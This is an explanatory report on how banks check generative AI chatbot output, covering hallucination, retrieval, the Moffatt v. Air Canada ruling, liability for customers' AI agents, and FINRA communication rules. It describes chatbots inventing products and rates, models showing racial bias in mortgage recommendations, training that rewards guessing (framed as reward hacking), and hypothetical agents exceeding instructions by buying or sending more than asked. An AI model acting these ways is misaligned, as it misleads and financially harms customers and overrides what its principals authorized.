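# Human checks on generative AI in banking: what the rules require and what chatbots may do

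## What does it mean for a person to verify a chatbot's output in a bank?

To verify a chatbot's output, a person compares it with something outside the system, such as a fee schedule, a customer's account or a legal requirement, and corrects or stops it if the two disagree. A chatbot is software that converses with customers or employees. Newer ones run on a language model, which writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Banks, brokers and lenders use generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code, to answer customers, write offers and prepare analysis for their own staff. Who checks the output, and when, differs a great deal between a chatbot that helps a loan officer and one that answers customers on their phones.

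The vocabulary for AI in banking is still unsettled. The US Treasury released an AI lexicon for the financial sector in February 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury releases first of AI resources* (2026) describes it as an aid to communication on matters from risk management to contracts. By November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, was using the term "super intelligence" (SI) where most people write "AI".

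### Scripted chatbots and language models

Bank chatbots are older than language models. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), reports that about 37 percent of the US population used one in 2022, and that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. Many were rule-based, using a decision tree or a list of keywords to select a reply that somebody had written in advance. Such a chatbot may not register a dispute unless the customer uses the expected words, and the CFPB collected complaints from people stuck in "doom loops" with no way to reach an employee. But rule-based chatbots are much easier to verify, because they have a finite set of replies and a compliance officer can read all of them before any customer does.

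A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has no such list. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. Engineers call this picking "sampling", and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should yield the same answer.

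A chatbot often does not give the same answer when asked the same question again. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. The order of addition therefore matters, and on a busy server the order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. This means an answer about a mortgage can vary with the number of other people's requests at that moment. Engineers can remove the effect by keeping the order of the calculations the same, but this slows the system somewhat.

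Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured how much model output varied on bank-type tasks at IBM, with sixteen runs per condition. At temperature zero, two small models returned identical text every time, while a much larger one did so in only 12.5 percent of runs. That figure is rough because it rests on sixteen runs (the 95 percent interval is 3.5 to 36 percent), and the count treated any changed character as a difference. Rewording the question produced more variation in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), where gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave distinct outputs in about 24 percent of exact repeats at temperature zero and 57 percent once the researchers altered the prompts. Answers worded differently may still state the same facts, but a reviewer who approves one answer has approved only that answer, and the next customer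 with the same question may receive a different one.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its sources. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates. Their explanation begins with the initial training on a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn; birthdays do not. They compare producing a valid statement with the easier task of sorting valid statements from errors, and prove that

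error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays the last two terms are small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from that training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The overdraft fee at one particular bank this month is a fact of the same sort: nothing else in the language predicts it.

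Later training could correct this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) accepts the argument but notes that it does not experimentally separate the effect of a model lacking the fact from the effect of rewarding it for guessing. The difference matters to a bank because it can supply a missing fact, but doing so does not undo training that favored guesses.

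### Supplying the bank's own documents

Banks supply the facts through retrieval. Software searches the bank's documents for passages close in meaning to the question and passes them to the model, with an instruction to answer only from those passages and cite them, or to reply "I don't know". *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which runs at more than 40 financial institutions. Several of the researchers work for the vendor, Backbase. In one example, the passages state that a savings account pays 2.5 percent on balances over $5,000 and that fees apply after six withdrawals a month. A good answer gives the rate, the balance condition and the withdrawal limit. An answer that gives only the rate would match the passages but mislead a customer with $800, whose balance is too low to earn it.

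Getting a model to abstain at the right times is hard. On 258 test questions, Katerenchuk and colleagues' untuned model replied "I don't know" 4.3 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 20.2 percent of the time. After training that included unanswerable questions, the rate was 12 percent. When they compared training methods, only 56 percent of the best version's refusals were correct.

Retrieval reduces a chatbot's errors but does not eliminate them. The search may return a passage on the right topic that lacks the answer. Two documents may conflict, such as last year's and this year's fee schedules. The model may also miss a detail in the middle of a long text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, lists all three causes. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that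 financial systems still contradict documents they have correctly retrieved. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a field test of one Korean financial service that about 22 percent of its answers contained hallucinations.

### Insights, offers and messages

A bank's uses of this technology produce three kinds of output: insights for staff, offers, and messages to customers. Insights belong to the back end, the internal work that customers do not see. Offers and messages belong to the front end. The division is a poor guide to risk on its own, because an internal summary can cost someone a loan. In its framework for examiners, the OCC (2026) notes that a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. (An AI agent, in the usual sense, is a language-model system that takes actions, such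 as moving money, as well as writing text.)

Suppose a loan officer working on a bakery's application asks for a one-page summary of three years of accounts. The system retrieves the files, the model writes the page, and the officer reads it before anyone acts on it. The officer can compare the revenue and debt figures with the accounts. The page then goes into the credit file, where the colleague who approves the loan can check it again, but this second check is weak unless that colleague also opens the accounts. If the model left out a tax debt, either of them could discover the omission only by reading the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

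A marketing employee might ask a chatbot to write an email inviting existing customers to move a balance to a new card at a low introductory rate. One person can check the draft against the card's terms, and the bank can then send the same words to 200,000 people. Somebody also has to check the recipient list, since an accurate email can reach customers for whom the card is a bad idea. If the chatbot writes a different email for each customer, one check no longer covers them all, and the bank must read every email, read a sample, or rely on checking the instructions and terms the chatbot works from.

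Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot at eleven at night about a $30 overdraft charge. The chatbot retrieves the transactions and the fee schedule, and the model writes that a card payment took the account $12 below zero. The customer reads this within seconds, before any employee has checked it, and may decide not to complain. Staff could have checked the fee schedule and a set of test questions before launch, and they can read transcripts the next morning. During the conversation, the chatbot can pass the customer to an employee, for instance when the customer disputes the fee. The bank could also have the model draft a reply for an employee to approve and send, but the customer would then have to wait for an answer.

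### In the loop, on the loop, and accountable

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) sets out the two terms that supervisors now use. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop monitors the running system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The loan officer is in the loop. An employee who watches a dashboard of overdraft conversations and can switch the chatbot off is on the loop, and has probably not read any given answer before the customer receives it.

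Being accountable for a chatbot is different from verifying its output. An executive can approve a chatbot's launch and take the blame for its failures without ever reading a conversation. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, asks whether banks could name, without making a phone call, the individual accountable for each AI agent in their critical processes. Naming that person would not show that anyone had checked the agent's work.

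Having a person in the loop does not guarantee a real check. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough, and that a reviewer of an automated decision needs sufficient information and independence to reach an objective view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on that view. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, criticize the design of these systems because developers leave almost all of the oversight to users and give them few means of doing it. For example, a loan officer who has ninety seconds per summary and no link to the accounts can verify very little of what they approve.

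### What a reviewer can check

Facts are the easiest part to check. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) instructs an automated judge to break an answer into short claims and mark each as supported by the documents, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous. A human reviewer could follow the same instructions just as well. Checking only the numbers would miss many errors. Of the 224 hallucinations that experts confirmed in Cho and colleagues' field test, 22 were number errors, 73 were fabricated details, and 65 were answers to questions that the retrieved documents did not answer.

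Checking that an answer is complete takes more knowledge, because the reviewer must know what it should include. A banking-support test in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) gives credit only if the system reached the right outcome and told the customer every required fact. The overdraft answer would fail such a test if it gave the right amount but omitted a required deadline for disputing the fee. A reviewer also needs to know the bank's procedures. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) has a category for answers that are coherent but conflict with real procedures, as when a chatbot directs a customer to a form that the bank has withdrawn.

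A reviewer cannot judge suitability from the text alone, because the same balance-transfer offer may help one customer and harm another. For legality, FINOS's *Regulatory Compliance and Oversight*, a guide from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, applies the same standards to AI output as to human work: marketing must be fair, clear and not misleading, financial advice must suit the client, and firms must keep records. Tone is the easiest quality to judge but also the easiest to forget. A reply to someone who has just lost savings to a fraudster can be accurate but too breezy. A call-center employee can judge tone and look up a fee but may not know which disclosures the law requires, and a lawyer who knows the disclosures may never see the account. A record that a person reviewed an answer therefore means little unless it also shows what that person checked.

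### Laws, rules and guidance

Some of these checks are compulsory and others only advisable, depending on whether they come from a law, a binding rule or supervisory guidance. Legislatures pass laws. Agencies issue binding rules under powers that a law gives them, and firms that break those rules face penalties. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a law, and Regulation B, which fills in its detail, is a binding rule. Supervisory guidance describes how an agency views a risk and what its examiners may look at. The OCC's (2026) April bulletin on model risk and its November framework are both guidance. Morrison Foerster points out that the framework sets no enforceable standards.

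Guidance still carries weight because the examiner who visits the bank has read it. An OCC speech (2024) quotes the scholars Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, who describe rulemaking as "highly choreographed" and public, and supervision as "mostly secret". A bank can therefore change its practice after talking with an examiner, without outsiders ever learning of the conversation.

Three kinds of authority matter here, and one agency sometimes does more than one of the jobs:

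- Conduct regulators, such as the CFPB or Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, police how firms treat their customers.
- Bank supervisors, such as the OCC or the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, examine whether a bank is sound and controls its risks.
- Data-protection authorities, such as Britain's Information Commissioner, enforce the law on personal data, including limits on automated decisions about people.

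## What goes wrong when nobody checks, and who is liable?

When a chatbot gives a bank customer a wrong answer and nobody corrects it, the harm is usually modest and easy to overlook, such as an avoidable fee, a missed deadline or a savings account that pays less than expected. The bank is generally responsible for what its own chatbot tells customers. It is much less clear who pays when a customer's own AI agent logs in and moves money. In autumn 2026, several large US banks rewrote their terms to make customers bear that loss.

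### Failures that matter in finance

The simplest failure is a false fee or rate. When the UK consumer group Which? asked five general chatbots for the best savings rates in 2026, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates. Customers find out that an account is invented when they try to open it, but they may not notice a wrong rate on a real account for months, because the account opens normally and pays less. If a chatbot quotes 4.5 percent and the account pays 3.5 percent, a customer with £10,000 earns £100 a year less than expected.

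Chatbots that rely on outdated information give answers that are no longer correct. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT referred someone looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. A bank's own chatbot has the same problem if it retrieves an old fee schedule.

Some answers leave out a condition, though every sentence in them may be true. Several of the investment tips that Which? collected left out the risks of investing and the usual advice to hold shares for at least five years. Such tips are unsuitable for someone who needs the money for a house deposit next year and could easily lose part of it by following them. Suitability depends on the customer, so the chatbot's questions matter. When asked "how much can I borrow for a mortgage?", ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity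 asked about both salary and deposit, while the two Google tools at first asked only about salary.

Chatbots can also give users answers that apply in a different country. ChatGPT and Gemini both wrote that travel insurers look back 60 to 180 days for existing medical conditions, which is American practice. UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A British traveler who had heart treatment a year ago and believed the chatbot would not declare it, and the insurer could then refuse the claim.

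A chatbot may offer something the firm's policy does not allow, such as a bank refund of an overdraft charge. Air Canada's chatbot did this with a discounted fare, and the resulting decision is the main ruling on who pays for a chatbot's mistake.

In other cases the chatbot misses what the customer is asking for. Suppose a customer writes, "I never made this payment and now I can't cover my rent." Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, requires a bank to investigate once a customer gives notice of an error, in speech or in writing. The bank generally has ten business days, or up to 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime. If the chatbot treats the message as a question about pending payments, the deadline may be running while nobody at the bank knows about the dispute. A chatbot may also miss a request for hardship help. When a borrower writes that they have lost their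 job and cannot make June's payment, it may reply with a list of payment dates, though the borrower needs a person who can change the payment plan.

Unequal treatment is the hardest of these failures to see. In 2024 researchers at Lehigh University and Babson College gave leading language models real US mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. Instructing the models to avoid bias sharply reduced the gap. A reviewer who checks outputs one at a time will miss such a gap, however careful they are, because each recommendation looks reasonable on its own. The refused applicant will miss it too, even though federal law already requires lenders to explain adverse credit decisions, as the US consumer-law center NCLC (2026) reminded Congress.

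### Tests on consumer money questions

Which? has published two tests of general chatbots. In the earlier one, in November 2025, researchers asked six tools 40 common consumer questions under controlled conditions, and experts rated the answers for accuracy, clarity, usefulness, relevance and ethical responsibility. The questions covered law, health, consumer rights and travel as well as money. TechRound lists all six scores, which ranged from 55 to 71 percent. MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025) reports that the faults included wrong information on investment criteria and links to unscrupulous tax-reclaim services.

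The 2026 test covered only personal finance. Researchers asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions on pensions, debt, investing, saving, insurance, equity release, tax and mortgages, and marked each answer out of 20 on five criteria.

| Tool | Nov 2025, all topics: overall (%) | 2026, money only: accuracy (%) | 2026, money only: overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 58 | 60 |
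| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 61 | 63 |
| Gemini | 69 | 67 | 68 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| Meta AI | 55 | – | – |

Every tool that appears in both tests scored lower in the second, but the questions and the marking had changed, and money questions may be harder than the average consumer question, so the lower scores do not mean that the tools got worse. The accuracy figures are average marks, so 67 percent does not mean that a third of the answers were false. An answer that gets much right but uses one outdated tax rate might earn 12 out of 20.

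Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. That is a fair criticism of the ranking, since one or two bad answers could move a tool several places. It is a weaker defence of the individual answers, because naming a savings product that does not exist is an error whatever the sample size. OpenAI replied that its own tests with search switched on gave different results. Paid versions might well have done better too, but many people use the free ones.

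All five tools scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. The gap was ten points for Perplexity and eight for ChatGPT. Readers who judge an answer by how well organized it is will therefore trust these tools too much. The tools did best on questions whose answers are easy to find online, such as how to pay off debt, how equity release works and how much the state pension is.

### Bank-run chatbots and analysts' questions

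These scores cannot be used to estimate the error rate of a bank's own chatbot, because general chatbots search the open web. Which? found them citing Reddit threads, a YouTube video promoting shares and an Instagram clip about tax-free savings accounts. Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with a paid link to a company that buys houses for cash, often for less than the market price. A chatbot that answers only from a bank's approved documents should avoid most of these problems, along with the confusion between British and American rules. It can still fail to notice a complaint or get some facts wrong.

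Measurements of bank-run systems are scarce because banks seldom publish them. The Korean field test by Cho and colleagues, one of the few from a live financial service, estimated that about 22 percent of answers contained hallucinations, meaning at least one unsupported statement. The Which? figures are average marks, so comparing them with that percentage can't show how much the approved documents help. A test that put the same customer questions to banks' chatbots and to general ones would measure this.

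Public finance benchmarks mostly test models on a different job, that of an analyst reading company filings. On a sample of 150 questions from FinanceBench, a 2023 benchmark now of historical interest, GPT-4 Turbo with a retrieval system answered wrongly or refused to answer 81 percent of the time. The Finance Agent benchmark from the testing company Vals AI is harder because the model has to find the filings itself and then do the calculations. The best model scored about 47 percent when the benchmark came out in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 61 percent in February 2026. Several stronger models have come out since, so these scores show how quickly models have improved but not how well they perform now.

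Better scores on such tests do not translate directly into better customer service, because the tests use analysts' questions that can be answered from public filings. The right response to a customer's question about a $30 charge often depends on that customer's account, a policy that changed last month, or whether the message was a complaint.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which gave the airline's actual policy of no refunds for travel that had already taken place.

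Moffatt bought the tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within the 90 days and sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada refused the reduction, though a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down. The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims.

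Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link. It relied on its contract terms too, but did not put the relevant part in evidence.

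Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, in which a claimant has to establish five things:

- the firm owed the customer a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- the firm was careless in making it;
- the customer reasonably relied on it;
- the customer lost money as a result.

The duty arose from the commercial relationship between an airline and its passenger. Rivers held that a company must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The link did not help the airline because Air Canada had not explained why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

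The ruling binds no other court, and Air Canada's defense was weak because it gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A bank could bring records of its testing, evidence that it corrected known errors promptly, and a notice beside the chat window asking customers to confirm important terms. Such evidence might defeat the claim, which depends on carelessness. A bank could also argue that relying on a chatbot for a large decision, such as whether to pay off a mortgage early, is less reasonable than relying on it for fare rules.

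But the core of the reasoning applies well to banks. They have at least as close a relationship with their customers as airlines do, and they also put chatbots on their own websites under their own names. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) in force from May defines the bank's online service to include "any chat, virtual assistant, or similar service". A bank with such a clause would struggle to argue that its chatbot is separate from the bank.

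### Why the bank answers for its own chatbot

In the United States, a customer may not need to show carelessness. The Consumer Financial Protection Act bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and matters to that customer's decision, whatever the bank intended and however well it tested. A bank with excellent records might therefore win a case like Moffatt's and still face action from its regulator over the same answer.

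The CFPB's 2023 study of chatbots applied this thinking to banks. It warned that a bank risks breaking federal consumer law when its chatbot gives inaccurate information, fails to recognize that a customer is invoking a legal right, or fails to protect the customer's data. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, made up of interpretive rules, policy statements, advisory opinions, circulars and bulletins. The chatbot study is a research report, which is none of these, and it never had legal force of its own. The duties it describes come from laws and binding rules that stay in force when the agency changes its priorities, although a bank may reasonably expect the agency to ask fewer questions about them.

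A bank can probably recover only a small part of its loss from the company that supplied the chatbot. The opinion piece on model risk in American Banker says a vendor's liability is usually limited to twelve months of fees. Suppose a bank pays a vendor $400,000 a year and the chatbot quotes a wrong fee to 20,000 customers, each of whom loses $60. Under that limit, the bank would bear at least $800,000 of the $1.2 million loss. Insurance may not cover the rest, since standard endorsements available from January 2026 let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The opinion piece also says courts are holding the organization that deploys the AI liable, though it names no case.

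There appears to be no published judgment or enforcement action from 2025 or 2026 against a financial firm over a chatbot's wrong answer. The closest case is a $2.5 million settlement that Massachusetts reached with the student lender Earnest in July 2025, over an automated lending model that the state alleged was discriminatory. The lack of chatbot cases is weak evidence that the chatbots are accurate, because losses are often too small to sue over and customers may never learn that the answer was wrong. Wells Fargo's agreement also sends most disputes to binding arbitration, which seldom produces a public ruling, and bars class actions.

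Someone who loses money because a UK bank's chatbot misled them can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but there is no equivalent route if the same wrong answer came from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The Mills Review, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority commissioned, discussed whether consumers could get compensation from AI firms for inaccurate advice, but Which? points out that they cannot yet do so.

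### When the customer's own agent moves the money

Customers may also use AI agents of their own. The bank does not build or choose these agents, and may not know that one has logged in. *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), from the US research center FinRegLab, listed responsibility for errors among the problems that such agents would bring to finance. In June 2026 Congressman Bill Foster raised the same worry and asked whether the law was ready for a payment that "goes off the rails". The Bank Policy Institute published his remarks as *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

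Large US banks at first tried to keep these agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported in October that Citi did not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, and that JPMorgan Chase would also block them. Bank of America was limiting their access until it had worked out who is liable for a payment that an agent authorizes, and wanted a person to approve money leaving an account. The banks had a financial motive as well as a safety one. They were also telling regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into higher-paying products, which would benefit customers but cost the banks money.

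Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks detected agents inside customer accounts and attempting transactions, which suggests that the bans didn't keep every agent out. An agent that logs in with the customer's own password can look much like the customer. So the banks turned to their contracts. In November Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on the US trade press, describes the terms. A customer who gives an agent their login details authorizes everything the agent then does, including actions that rest on a misunderstanding or exceed the customer's instructions. Citi accepts no duty to check that the agent's actions match those instructions. If the login details leak, Citi also treats what other people do with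 them as authorized, which would include a thief's transfers. The terms make an exception where the law provides otherwise.

Other banks made similar changes within weeks. PNC revised its terms on November 18, and Citizens emailed customers to warn them that they are responsible for whatever an AI assistant does. Wells Fargo reserves the right to treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to the summary of its terms from November 24, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). This extends to software a rule that the bank already applied to people. Its May 2026 agreement counted transactions by a customer's human representatives as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend".

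Under another clause in the November summary, customers who let someone else use their account are responsible for what that person does, including through Wells Fargo's own AI tools. If a customer's brother has access and asks the bank's assistant to send $500 to a friend, the customer is responsible for that payment. The clause does not obviously cover the case where the brother asks for $500 and the assistant sends $5,000. That is the bank's mistake, and Regulation E counts an incorrect transfer as an error that the bank must investigate and correct.

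The broker Robinhood offers accounts built for AI agents. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, these accounts keep the agent's funds separate, set limits and include a kill switch, but the customer carries the risk. This arrangement is easier to defend than a disclaimer alone, because the limits cap what the customer can lose.

### Whether the new terms would hold

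For US bank accounts, liability depends largely on whether a transfer was "unauthorized" under Regulation E. If it was, the law caps the customer's loss. The cap is $50 if the customer reports a stolen password or card within two business days of learning of the theft, and higher if the customer reports it later. The bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorized. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind the regulation, voids any contract term that waives the customer's rights under it, so a bank cannot use its contract to define a theft as an authorized payment.

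Banks have their strongest case for holding the customer liable when an agent simply makes a mistake. Suppose a customer gives an agent their password and asks it to buy one plane ticket, and it buys four. The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation E covers a customer who gives access to someone, such as a family member or co-worker, who then does more than the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. Applied to AI agents, this rule would support the banks. But the commentary is about people, and the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, which an AI agent is not. A bank could reply that the company running the agent is an organization, and that the customer gave the password to that company. According to the reports that 송 relays, neither courts nor regulators appear to have tested the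 question.

Theft is different. Suppose a criminal breaks into the agent's provider, steals the stored password and moves $2,000 out of the account. This looks like an ordinary unauthorized transfer, because the customer gave the password only to the provider and got no benefit from the transfer. The bank might argue that giving an AI company the password was careless, but the commentary says carelessness does not raise the customer's liability, even for someone who writes their PIN on their debit card. On this reading, a customer who reports the theft promptly owes at most $50, while Citi's terms alone would leave them owing $2,000. Citi's exception for applicable law may well decide such a case in the customer's favor. But customers who read only the terms might never file a claim, and the clause would then save the bank money even though it is unenforceable.

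Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a US law firm, warns of the opposite result, that banks may end up paying for the mistakes of agents they never chose. Its starting example is an ordering system that told a restaurant to prepare 260 chicken nuggets. Kitchen staff can see that such an order is absurd. But if another agent takes the order and charges the customer, perhaps nobody notices until the customer disputes the payment with the bank. Making banks pay would give them a strong reason to block every outside agent, including the ones that would find customers a better savings rate. If customers had to pay instead, they would need to supervise software that they use because they don't want to do the work themselves. The agent's provider is often best able to prevent the error, but the banks' terms and Regulation E deal mainly with the bank and its customer.

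Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial-services attorneys expect AI agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation soon. Regulators may act earlier. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* relayed a report that they are looking at banks' liability policies and whether they are unfair. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A bank can argue that customers can avoid the injury by keeping their passwords private. That argument is fairly good when a customer ignored a clear warning and let an agent trade on their behalf, but weaker once agents are an ordinary way to pay bills and the loss comes from a break-in at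 a company whose security the customer could not check.

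## Must a person approve what a chatbot tells or offers a customer?

In most cases no law requires a person to approve a chatbot's message before a customer reads it. The law requires the message to be accurate and fair, and the firm decides how to achieve that. The main exception is US brokerage, where a qualified supervisor must approve most mass communications before the firm uses them. In July 2026 the industry's regulator proposed to drop this requirement, partly because of generative AI. Hong Kong's securities regulator, by contrast, asked in 2024 for human review of investment advice written by a language model.

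### Three classes of communication at US brokerages

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization that writes and enforces rules for US brokerages, which it calls members. Its Rule 2210 governs what they write to the public. The rule covers a brokerage that belongs to a banking group, but not the bank's own chatbot for checking accounts. Regulatory Notice 26-14, FINRA's *Communications with the Public* (2026), describes the rule's three classes of written communication:

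- A retail communication goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days.
- Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days.
- An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, such as pension funds.

Only retail communications need approval in advance. A registered principal, meaning a supervisor qualified for the product, must approve each one before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. According to FINRA's FAQ on the rule, a principal registered only for investment companies and variable contracts cannot approve a retail communication about a business development company, a kind of fund that lends to businesses. A firm that advertises its full range of products may therefore need several principals.

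A firm writes its own procedures for reviewing correspondence and institutional communications. The procedures don't have to require reading every communication before it is sent, but a firm that doesn't require this must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and check that staff follow them.

Some retail communications also don't need advance approval. Posts on interactive online forums, such as social media status updates, are exempt. So are messages that neither make a financial recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. FINRA gives general market commentary and a factual explanation of an individual retirement account as examples. The firm must still supervise these messages as it supervises correspondence.

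Messages of every class must be fair and balanced, with no false, exaggerated or misleading claims. An advertisement needs a principal's approval as well, and that approval does not excuse misleading claims. FINRA checks for missing approvals. Its page of examination findings, *Communications with the Public* (the same title as the notice), lists firms' failure to approve fixed posts by paid influencers before they appeared.

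### Where a chatbot's replies belong

In May 2024 FINRA added two answers about AI. In the first, it states that a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or a machine generates them. In the second, it explains that a chatbot's messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them, and that the firm must supervise them accordingly.

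A reply written for one customer looks like correspondence, so no principal has to approve it first. But if the chatbot gives 26 retail customers the same paragraph within a month, recommending a fund, it looks like a retail communication and needs approval. This distinction is hard to apply to language models, because they may recommend the same fund in 26 differently worded paragraphs. FINRA's answer does not explain how similar replies must be to count as one communication. It also does not mention the exception for interactive forums, although a chat is at least as interactive as a status update.

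Whether a chatbot's reply needs approval can also depend on what it says. If a customer asks what an individual retirement account is and the chatbot explains the tax rules, that kind of factual explanation needs no approval, even if thousands of people receive it. If the chatbot adds that the firm's own account has the lowest fees in the industry, the reply promotes a service. The firm would have to predict which reply the model will write to know whether a principal must approve it.

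A firm must supervise replies even when they are classed as correspondence. Its procedures must identify and properly handle customer complaints and instructions, among other things. If a brokerage chatbot mistakes a complaint for a general question, the firm therefore has a gap in its supervision as well as in its customer service. If the chatbot recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer, Regulation Best Interest, a separate federal rule on recommendations, also applies.

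FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, says in a published answer that a firm may link to further explanation but may not use the linked page to correct a message that is false or misleading on its face. This guidance would count against a brokerage that argued, as Air Canada did in the Moffatt case, that its chatbot's wrong reply linked to the right policy.

### Questions about future returns

Rule 2210 generally bans predictions of investment performance, but a customer might naturally ask a brokerage's chatbot, "How much will I have in twenty years?" The ban has long had three exceptions: invented examples that illustrate a mathematical principle, some tools for analyzing investments, and price targets in analysts' research. A chatbot could probably use the first exception to show that saving $500 a month at a constant 5 percent return would produce about $205,500 in twenty years. If it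 attached the 5 percent to a particular fund, the example would look more like a forecast.

In October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve FINRA's rule changes, approved a fourth exception for projected performance and targeted returns. Almazora (2026) reports in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that the firm must have policies to ensure that a projection suits the likely finances and aims of its audience. It must also explain the assumptions and risks, and keep records of where the projection came from. FINRA said such communications should go only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, and the exception generally does not cover messages to a mass audience. It is therefore of little use for a chatbot open to every customer. If a chatbot passes on a fund sponsor's projection to a suitable audience,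 the firm need not verify every assumption, but it must evaluate the source and judge whether the available information supports the figure.

### Why advance approval does not fit a live chat

Suppose a brokerage's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day, with five replies in each. At one minute per reply, principals would need 833 hours to review one day's output, so the firm would need more than 100 full-time principals. Customers would also have to wait for each answer, and most would probably call instead.

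A firm can avoid this by having the chatbot choose among replies that a principal has already approved. FINRA treats seminar scripts in much the same way. A sales script used with more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and the firm approves it once, in advance. Pre-approved replies work for common questions with stable answers. But the language model then only improves a scripted chatbot's search for the right reply, and the chatbot cannot answer a question that nobody anticipated.

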